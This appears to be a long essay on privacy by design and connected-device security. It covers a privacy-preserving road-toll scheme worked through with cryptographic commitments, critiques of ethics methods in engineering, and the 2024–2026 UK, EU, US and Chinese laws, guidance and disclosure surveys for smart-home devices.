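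Seda Gürses, Carmela Troncoso and Claudia Diaz argued in *Engineering Privacy by Design* (2011) that engineers can't build anything from privacy by design principles. Some definitions are circular because they explain privacy by design as putting privacy by design into a system. The abstract of Diaz's 2011 Oxford Internet Institute talk of the same name calls the principles "vague" and notes that they leave many open questions for anyone applying them.

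The principle that privacy need not reduce a system's other functions is also doubtful, since Ring owners lose features when they use end-to-end encryption.

Writing the idea into law did not make it much clearer. In *Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2017), the legal scholar Lee Bygrave grants that Article 25 of the GDPR is considerably stronger than the EU's earlier rules, but argues that it is unclear about methods, poorly communicated to the engineers who must carry it out, and gives them too little incentive to do so.

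Gürses, Troncoso and Diaz wanted engineers to begin with data minimisation. The engineers first state exactly what the system has to do, then look for the least data it needs to do it. They then consider who might attack the system, work out what each party needs protection from, and build and test the result. *Engineering Privacy by Design* (Troncoso, 2017) presents the two cases behind this method, an electronic petition that doesn't record who signed and a road toll that doesn't record where people drive. Diaz and her colleagues didn't want the method to become another checklist. In announcing her seminar, the Oxford Internet Institute warned against lists that a company can tick off for compliance while the risks remain.

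### A road toll that does not collect routes

A government that wants to charge drivers according to where and when they drive can fit each car with a box that sends its location to a server. The server works out the bill, but it then holds a record of where everybody has been. Balasch, Rial, Troncoso and colleagues in Leuven designed a system called PrETP in which the box works out the bill itself. Drivers have a reason to cheat, so the authority must be able to check a bill without seeing the journeys behind it.

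A cryptographic *commitment* makes this possible. The box fixes a number now and can reveal it later but can't change it, as if the number were in a sealed envelope. As a simplified example, suppose a car uses three stretches of road that cost 3, 1 and 2 euros. For each stretch, the box picks a random number, calculates 2^price × 3^random, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23.

| Stretch | Price | Random number | Calculation | Sealed number |
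|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, 8:00 | 3 | 4 | 2³ × 3⁴ = 648 | 4 |
| Bridge, 8:20 | 1 | 2 | 2¹ × 3² = 18 | 18 |
| City centre, 8:40 | 2 | 3 | 2² × 3³ = 108 | 16 |

The box sends the server the sealed numbers 4, 18 and 16, the total price of 6 euros, and the sum of the random numbers, 9. The server multiplies the sealed numbers to get 1,152, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. It then multiplies 2⁶ by 3⁹ to get 1,259,712, which also leaves a remainder of 2. The remainders match because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents, so the sealed prices must add up to the total. The server can therefore check the bill without receiving any information about the bridge.

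The sealed number 4 doesn't reveal the price of the ring road, because a price of 1 and a random number of 7 would also have produced it. With numbers this small, a box programmed to cheat could find that alternative and later report the lower price. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find such alternatives for them. The box also has to prove that each sealed price is on the official price list, since otherwise it could lower the bill by adding an imaginary stretch of road priced at minus three euros.

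A driver could still leave out a stretch altogether, so the authority also needs roadside cameras. The box seals the place and time of each stretch along with its price. If a camera photographs the car on the bridge at 8:20, the authority asks the box to open the record for that moment. The box reveals the place, the time, the price of 1 and the random number 2, and the authority confirms that they give 18. A box that had left out the bridge would have no record to open. If a driver hides 20 of 200 stretches in a month and the authority checks ten at random, it has about a 65 per cent chance of catching at least one. The authority sees only the parts of the journey where it had already photographed the car.

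Each check also reveals a camera's location to the driver. Meiklejohn, Mowery and colleagues pointed out in *The Phantom Tollbooth* that drivers could pool this information and pay only on the roads with cameras, and they redesigned the checks to hide the locations. Engineers could make that improvement because the system's goals were precise enough for someone to show where it failed.

PrETP reduces how far drivers have to trust the authority, but the car's box still collects as much data, since it needs the whole route to calculate the fee. In a later talk, Troncoso (2017) describes the overall goal as minimising privacy risks and the trust that people must place in others. But if a couple share the car, one of them might still read the other's journeys from the box, so a household threat model would have to include that.

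Troncoso lists a "well defined functionality" as a starting assumption, which here means charging people depending on how they drive. The method therefore starts after somebody has decided what the system is for. It can't show whether a night nurse with no bus should pay the same toll as a banker, or whether a fuel tax would be fairer. But engineers can use it to prove that an authority doesn't need everybody's routes to charge them, which matters politically when an authority claims that it does.

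### Power and neutral tools

Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, defended this kind of work more broadly in *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (2015), written after Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance. "Cryptography rearranges power," he wrote, because it determines who can do what with which information, so he thought cryptographers make political choices whether or not they mean to. One of his examples is identity-based encryption, which can use a person's email address as the key for sending them secret messages. This is convenient, but a central authority issues everyone's private keys and could therefore read all their messages.

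Rogaway's argument supports both the critics of neutrality and the defenders of engineering. If one design can give power to an authority, another can take some away, as the toll box does. But the weaker party rarely chooses the design. A toll authority has to agree to go without drivers' routes, and in exposure notification the privacy protections took power from governments and left more of it with Apple and Google.

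In *The social nature of technology fixes*, Hight and Norbisrath (2021) defend engineering with the opposite argument, that technological fixes are neutral and people dislike them because they expect technology to solve problems of human behaviour. Eyeglasses are a technological fix for poor sight, and people don't complain that they leave the cause untreated. By contrast, a copper company in Montana fitted a device in 1923 that cut its smelter's arsenic emissions to about a third, then sold some of the captured arsenic to insecticide makers. By some estimates, the smelter still released about 25 tons of arsenic a day.

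Hight and Norbisrath's longest example is the London Ambulance Service's computer dispatch system, introduced in October 1992. Some ambulances took as long as three hours to leave, and at least 20 people may have died as a result. The designers had largely ignored the dispatchers and crews, and had assumed that people working under great stress would enter nearly perfect information. For the next system, managers began by asking the staff what they needed and tested prototypes with them, and that system worked. Hight and Norbisrath conclude that the idea of computer dispatch was sound and that the fault lay in how people had developed it.

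They are right that calling something a technological fix doesn't show that it is bad, but their example is poor evidence for neutrality. The assumption that dispatchers never make mistakes was part of the 1992 system and would have caused trouble for even the most careful user. The example also shows that it is easier to include people when they want the same thing. Everyone involved wanted ambulances to arrive quickly, while a landlord and a tenant may disagree about whether a sensor should exist.

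### Do engineers use these methods?

A standard from the engineering association IEEE turns much of this into a routine. Under *IEEE Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), usually called IEEE 7000, a team describes the system and its surroundings, asks the people affected what harms and benefits they expect, and ranks the values that come up. The team then writes "ethical value requirements" from those values, chooses design features according to the risk of violating them, and keeps records of these steps.

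Such records might have shown the smart speaker team what its requirement left out. But the standard prescribes a process and leaves the choice of values to the organisation. A company can follow every step and still rank its customers' convenience above the privacy of their visitors.

Interviews with engineers suggest that many don't work this way even with a single value. For *Privacy by Designers* (2018), Irit Hadar and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers and found that they discussed privacy in the vocabulary of data security, so they thought mostly about outside threats and less about what the company itself did with the data. They also preferred policies, such as rules on who may open a file, to architectures that avoid collecting the data. A developer with those habits would encrypt the car's location on its way to the toll server without considering the sealed numbers.

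In 2019, Kathrin Bednar, Sarah Spiekermann and Marc Langheinrich interviewed six senior engineers at leading technology companies and research institutions to find out whether engineers were ready for privacy by design. The engineers felt they had little responsibility, control or autonomy in the matter, and dealing with lawyers frustrated them. Six people can't represent a profession, but these six were experienced and held strong positions, so junior engineers probably have even less control.

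Training alone may not be enough. Awanthika Senarath and Nalin Arachchilage (2018) gave 36 developers a design task with instructions to build in privacy, and the developers had trouble turning the instructions into features. Leonardo Iwaya, Muhammad Ali Babar and Awais Rashid interviewed 30 practitioners in nine countries for *Privacy Engineering in the Wild* (2023) and found that laws such as the GDPR had improved both their behaviour and their companies' culture, though managers' priorities still strongly influenced what engineers did.

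There is less evidence about methods that cover more than privacy. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that researchers have mostly used and studied value sensitive design and similar methods in universities, where people are more receptive to moral questions than in companies. Consulting the people affected and employing an ethicist take time and money, which start-ups under pressure from investors rarely spare. None of these studies compared devices that companies built with such a method with similar devices they built without it. Companies therefore seem to use these methods seldom, but the studies don't show that the methods fail when companies do use them.

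### Ethical solutionism

Companies might adopt all these methods and still misuse them. In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) says that many people have responded to the failures of technological solutionism with an "ethical solutionism", which treats principles, toolkits and training as the new remedy for social problems. His main example is software that meets a mathematical definition of fairness while the institutions that use it stay as unjust as before. He argues that ethics programmes focus on individual engineers, who have little power over company strategy, and on how to build a technology better instead of whether to build it.

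Green cites research on Silicon Valley companies that look for ethical practices "which the organization is not yet doing but is capable of doing". This is close to the "doability" test that developers applied to the Open IoT Mark. He also recounts how the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, one of four ethicists among the 52 members of a European Commission expert group on AI, was assigned to draft "red lines" for uses that should never be allowed. Industry representatives had the red lines removed, and the group published ethics guidelines that advised companies on how to build AI but did not list anything they should not build.

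Mittelstadt reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and regulators who can end their careers. AI developers have little of this, and makers of connected doorbells don't have much more. Mittelstadt also reports that codes of ethics change behaviour only when organisations make them part of their culture and enforce them. He therefore wants ethics to address companies as well as engineers, and he wants developers of high-risk systems to be licensed.

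He also warns against treating moral disagreement as a flaw that better design can remove. "Ethics is a process, not a destination," he writes, and serious people should expect to go on disagreeing. On this view, a doorbell company that adds encryption before launch still has to keep listening to the people its cameras record and be willing to change the product.

However, a process can become a ritual as easily as a checklist can. A company may consult neighbours every year and do nothing with what they say. The enforcement Mittelstadt demands would partly solve this problem, but the process also has to include Winner's early choice, so that it can end with a decision not to build a product or to withdraw one. Sarah Spiekermann, who helped write IEEE 7000, lists readiness to give up an investment among the principles of her own version of the method. Few companies are likely to do so often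 without outside pressure.

Green criticizes the belief that a company's commitment to ethics will produce ethical technology. His criticism doesn't refute the claim that devices can embody values, and he relies on something like that claim when he says that technologies are not neutral. The embodied value account gives little support to the belief he criticizes, because under that account designers must show that proper use of the device promotes the value, and their intentions don't count as proof.

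The toll box also withstands this criticism, for the narrow purpose its designers chose. Mittelstadt says that value-conscious methods can't inject a value into a system and struggle to show how far a product reflects one. That is true of fairness or dignity, but a cryptographer can prove that the server doesn't receive the routes. Such a design also helps critics, because it refutes the excuse that a service can't work without the data. It would become ethical solutionism only if the authority used the proof to dismiss people who object to the toll itself.

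Value sensitive design is still useful for finding out who a device affects and what they object to. Using it doesn't certify that a product is ethical, because the people who commission the product don't have to act on the findings. If a company surveys postal workers, learns that many of them strongly oppose having their faces scanned, and releases the feature anyway, its researchers may still have followed the method fully.

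## Do security laws and labels widen the narrow view or repeat it?

A company can ignore its researchers' findings when other people bear the consequences. Similarly, a good technical security measure can exist for years without anyone paying to use it. Governments have responded with laws, guidance and labels for connected devices. These could make companies consider people they had left out, or they could make the developers' short list of privacy and security features a legal requirement.

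### Who pays for a hijacked camera

If a botnet uses a home camera to flood a hospital's website with traffic, the hospital suffers the damage, so the camera's owner has little reason to pay for prevention. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as a lack of technical measures. He wrote that people who would happily spend $100 to protect their own computers were unlikely to spend even $1 to stop those computers from attacking Amazon or Microsoft.

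The maker also has little financial reason to provide updates. If it sells 100,000 cameras at a profit of £5 each and security updates cost £150,000 a year, five years of updates would cost £750,000, which is more than the £500,000 it earned. It could charge £7.50 more per camera to cover the updates, but shoppers can't tell from the box whether updates will arrive, so many will buy a cheaper camera.

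Law can give companies a reason to take security seriously by making them bear the losses when it fails. In Anderson's example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while British customers had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and suffered waves of fraud. American banks had a reason to spend their security budgets well, and they had less fraud even though they spent less.

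DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a study for Britain's technology ministry, suggests that device makers were also failing to take easy security measures. Researchers surveyed 33 makers shortly before a security law took effect in April 2024. The makers generally found its requirements straightforward, except for stating how long updates would last. Yet only 52 per cent had introduced unique passwords on all their products, 58 per cent had a public contact for reporting flaws, and 27 per cent stated an update period. The figures across all makers may have been lower, since the researchers had approached 394 and some refused to take part for fear of revealing that they did not comply.

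### The rules in December 2026

The British law, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, has three requirements. Default passwords must be unique and hard to guess. The maker must publish a contact for reporting flaws and say when it will reply. It must also state the minimum period for which it will provide security updates. The law doesn't set a minimum length for this period, so a maker can meet the requirement by stating a period of six months. The penalty for breaking the law can reach £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Australia has applied similar rules to devices made since 4 March 2026.

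The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes much further, but most of it applies only from 11 December 2027. From then on, makers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and they must turn on automatic security updates by default where appropriate. They must also provide free security updates for a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product, with a minimum of five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the end date before they pay.

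One part of the Act, the duty to report attacks, has applied since 11 September 2026. Makers must warn their national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a remedy becoming available. They must also tell the affected users. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a government guide, explains that this duty covers older products but the design rules do not. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's summary, adds that the reporting duty continues after support ends, while the duty to deal with flaws does not. A maker may therefore have to report that criminals are exploiting a flaw in a ten-year-old camera without having to fix it under this Act.

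The five-year rule helps the careful camera maker, because its rivals will have to pay for updates too, but it is harder on small companies. A start-up that has sold 5,000 cameras would spend £150 per camera on the same five years of updates. If the company closes, the Act requires it to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but nobody has to take over the updates. Qardio, which made heart monitors, stopped shipping products in late 2024, but customers reported that it kept taking orders until August 2025.

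The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, gives makers another reason to provide updates. It treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation when a defect, including a missing security update, injures them or destroys their data. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company whose website is knocked offline by a botnet cannot use it to get compensation from the camera's maker. Botnets often attack companies, so the law leaves much of Anderson's problem unsolved.

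Article 25 of the GDPR has applied since 2018 and covers the use of personal data as well as its security. It requires data protection by design, and it requires organisations to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The duty falls on whoever decides why and how to use the data. For a connected device, that is often the maker but may also be an app developer or an advertising company. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

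The United States has chosen a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, for devices that pass tests in an independent laboratory. The Federal Communications Commission approved the scheme in March 2024, but Consumer Reports still described it as "planned" in October 2026.

China's newest rules address ordinary frustrations with smart home devices that a privacy and security checklist would miss. *智能家居规范发展需“标准+法律”双轨并进*, a November 2026 report in the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily, opens with a man who spent days setting up his household devices again after replacing his router. Chinese consumers made 29,000 official complaints about smart home products in 2025, often about exaggerated claims, failed updates or devices that did not work together. In September 2026, eight government departments promised mandatory standards to make different brands compatible. Since May, another standard has graded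 appliances from L1 to L5 by how "smart" they are and required makers to explain what the smart functions do. A guide to assessing risk, which takes effect in February 2027, covers privacy and data security. The rules say little about people who live with a device that somebody else controls.

### What a laboratory can test

Some of these duties are easy to check, while others require a judgment about purpose, necessity or the people affected.

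| Duty | Where it comes from | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unique default passwords | UK | Compare several devices and look for a pattern |
| Encryption of relevant data | EU, from December 2027 | Record the device's traffic and stored data |
| Automatic security updates on by default | EU, from December 2027 | Unpack a new device and look at its settings |
| A contact for reporting flaws | UK; EU, from December 2027 | Visit the maker's website |
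| A support period that reflects expected use | EU, from December 2027 | Judge how long people can reasonably expect the device to last |
| Only the data necessary for the purpose | GDPR; Cyber Resilience Act, from December 2027 | Judge what the purpose is and whether less data would do |
| Freely given consent | GDPR | Judge whether people could refuse without losing something they needed |
| Measures suited to the risk to people | GDPR | Judge who could come to harm, and how badly |

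Outsiders can check most of the first four duties without the company's help, so these duties are easy to enforce. The last four cover more of what people object to, but a company can argue about each of them. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, for example, a product may process only data that is "necessary in relation to the intended purpose", and the maker describes that purpose in the instructions. Nissenbaum identified this circularity, and a regulator can avoid it only by questioning the purpose itself.

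In June 2026 Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published final guidance on smart devices, meant to help makers with such judgments. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) summarises the guidance in five points. Makers should build in privacy from the start and collect only the data they strictly need. Consent must be a real choice that is as easy to withdraw as to give. Makers should explain in plain language, at relevant moments, how they use data. Most will have to assess the risks of that use before they begin. Makers must also keep devices secure throughout their lives.

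In its draft section *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?*, the ICO turned these ideas into questions for product teams. It asked whether they needed personal information at all, whether they could achieve their purpose less intrusively, and how they would give choices to several users of one device. It also warned that people without an account may struggle to find out what happens to their information. The team that added a delete button to its smart speaker could not have answered these questions by testing the button.

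The ICO's *Smart doorbells (commercial use)* gives an example of such a judgment. An office wants a camera at its entrance, which faces the windows of another building. The owners mount the doorbell sideways so that it films only people at the door, set it to record only when somebody presses the button, and put up a sign. A laboratory would give the doorbell the same result if it pointed at the neighbours' windows, because laboratory tests don't take into account where a doorbell hangs or whom it films.

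### Have the laws changed what makers do?

There is more evidence about the duties that outsiders can check. *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* (Higginbotham, 2026) describes Consumer Reports' third annual review of smart home companies. Researchers searched online for a way to report a security flaw to each of 80 makers, read the makers' policies when the search failed, and sent every company a questionnaire. They found an easy-to-find contact for 84 per cent of the companies, although the article names only 11 without one, which would imply 86 per cent. About 16 other companies had a contact but no formal programme explaining how they handle reports.

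The figure shows that most well-known makers now take the basic step of providing a contact, but not that they fix the flaws. Fewer companies also answered the questionnaire, 25 compared with 52 the previous year. Nor does the figure show much effect from the new EU duty, since the proportion without a contact has hardly changed from the year before, when it was 10 of 75 makers. The larger improvement came earlier. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya’ Gonna Call?* reported that 28 per cent of the 75 makers in a previous survey had no contact. Higginbotham suggests that two companies may have added contacts because of the Cyber Resilience Act. That is possible, but the Act's requirement to have a disclosure policy doesn't apply until December 2027. Only the duty to report to the authorities began in September.

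Lesser-known brands do much worse. Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), in *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT*, looked at 491 makers and found that 41 per cent gave security researchers a way to contact them, up from 10 per cent in 2018. Only 28 per cent also said how long a reply would take, as British law requires. Of 68 makers new to the list, just 16 had a policy. At the present rate, every maker would have one by about 2040, though the EU's rules should speed this up.

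Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of the most popular devices in large shops. In British shops, the share of makers with a policy rose from 73 per cent in 2024 to 86 per cent in 2025, and three retailers reached 100 per cent. John Moor, head of the IoT Security Foundation, which published the survey, attributes the British shops' results to British law. However, American shops improved by more, from 45 per cent to between 77 and 78, without an equivalent federal law. Global companies may have written a single policy for all countries. The Walmart sample also shrank from 29 makers in 2024 to the 15 most popular in 2025, and popular brands are more likely to have a policy.

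Some makers have met the requirement with policies that are not much use. Several new policies were in the legal section of a website or could be found only through a search engine. Tefal's manuals linked to a policy page that no longer loaded. Peloton, which makes exercise bikes, handled only 11 per cent of reports within the times its reporting service recommends. Panesar and colleagues caution that hardware flaws can take a long time to fix, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a bike needs a reply as well as somewhere to report it.

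They also found a vehicle tracker on Walmart's website with no brand name at all. A law that puts duties on makers is hard to apply when nobody can tell who the maker is. This gap is serious because a cheap, anonymous tracker is the kind of device an abusive partner might buy.

Enforcement has been quiet so far. Britain's product regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, is responsible for the password and update rules. It groups the enforcement actions it published for October 2025 to March 2026 under construction products and product safety, with no separate heading for device security. The law firm CMS describes the regulator's approach as "proportionate and pragmatic". That may be sensible for a new law, but six of the 15 popular makers that Panesar and colleagues found on Amazon's British site still had no disclosure policy more than a year after the law took effect.

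The wider duties depend even more on enforcement, because outsiders can seldom see whether a company needed the data it collected. The consumer group Which? welcomed the ICO's guidance but said, in the ICO's *Think your smart toaster is just making toast?* (2026), that guidance "on its own isn't enough" and that companies that ignore the rules must face consequences. The ICO plans to examine the makers of connected televisions, which are in 70 per cent of British homes. Its response to televisions that collect too much data will be a better test of the guidance than any survey of privacy policies.

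### Would a label help?

Labels are meant to help shoppers who can't tell a secure camera from an insecure one. Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues tested a label modelled on the nutrition information on food packets. In a 2021 study of 1,371 people recruited online, participants generally recognised the riskier practices on the label. They were also more willing to buy a device if its maker did not keep or share their data. But people did not always want the safer device, sometimes because they expected it to be less convenient.

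People may say they would buy something without meaning it, so the team ran a second experiment, published in 2023, that gave 180 participants a reason to state what they would really pay. They were willing to pay a significant premium for better privacy and security. The largest premium was for storing data on the company's servers in a form that did not identify them. They placed the least value on logging in with a second proof of identity, mainly because it was a nuisance. Similarly, only a small share of Ring's customers had chosen that protection when it was optional.

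These experiments suggest that a clear label could reward some careful makers. But the participants were paying attention to the label, and a shopper comparing twenty cameras may not be. A better test would be to label products in some shops but not in others and compare the sales.

A label also can't solve the hospital's problem, because even a shopper who understands it fully has little reason to pay more for a camera that won't attack strangers. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses both problems by making support periods visible and setting a minimum. A voluntary mark can only make them visible, although one checked by an independent laboratory is harder to fake than a self-assessment like the one that grew out of the Open IoT Mark.

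### A missing social element or a longer checklist?

There is a good case that law supplies what engineering lacks. It can require every competitor to bear a cost that no company would choose to bear alone, and it can give a say to people who never bought the device. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), in which the ICO entered its guidance for an award, notes that a citizen jury contributed to the guidance. The GDPR requires companies assessing a high-risk use of data to seek the views of the people concerned, where appropriate. In 2021 a judge in Oxford ruled that a man's Ring devices had breached his neighbour's data protection rights, partly because their microphones could pick up sound from further away than he needed to deter thieves, a fault that no security test would have found.

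Yet product security law mostly keeps the threat model that researchers used for smart locks. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection from "unauthorised access", but an abusive partner with a valid password is authorised. The Act requires a device to record access to its data, which could help a survivor see who had been watching. But it also requires that "the user" can opt out of this recording, and the user who controls the settings may be the abuser. The Act also requires that people can reset a product, which could help either partner, as with the smart lock.

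The ICO's guidance came closer to addressing this problem. The draft's example of physical harm was a burglar getting past a smart lock. Two of the 13 responses to the consultation pointed out that people use connected devices for domestic abuse. The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* records that the final version acknowledges domestic violence and coercive behaviour, and that the regulator did not think a more detailed discussion of specific harms was necessary. The regulator added examples of controls for homes with several users, but the guidance still gives product teams little help in deciding what to build when an account holder is hostile.

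Defenders of the present laws can reply that product rules don't have to do everything. Controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner has been a crime in England and Wales since 2015, so a survivor there can go to the police whatever the lock's designers intended. But the police usually act after the harm, and many devices don't keep the evidence a survivor needs.

A legal minimum can also become the limit of what companies attempt. The compliance engineer in China who defined the minimum standard, not the upper limit, was doing the job in an ordinary way. In Europe the minimum may also limit governments, because the Cyber Resilience Act bars member states from setting extra cybersecurity requirements for the sale of a product on matters the Act covers. A country that wanted every connected lock to show all its users who else had access might have to argue that this was a rule about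 domestic abuse rather than cybersecurity.

Panesar and colleagues complain that a draft European standard on handling reports of security flaws is complicated and "primarily geared for compliance testing". It would, for example, let a company use its customer service address for these reports, which has gone badly for researchers in the past, so the standard falls short even on security.

A checklist can take a wider view. A laboratory could answer some of Brown and colleagues' questions with a yes or a no, such as whether a second user can see which phones are connected, and a standard could require that feature as easily as it requires encryption. Somebody would first have to decide whether the second user should have the right to see this even when the account holder objects. The people who need that right most are unlikely to be among the 13 who answer a consultation.
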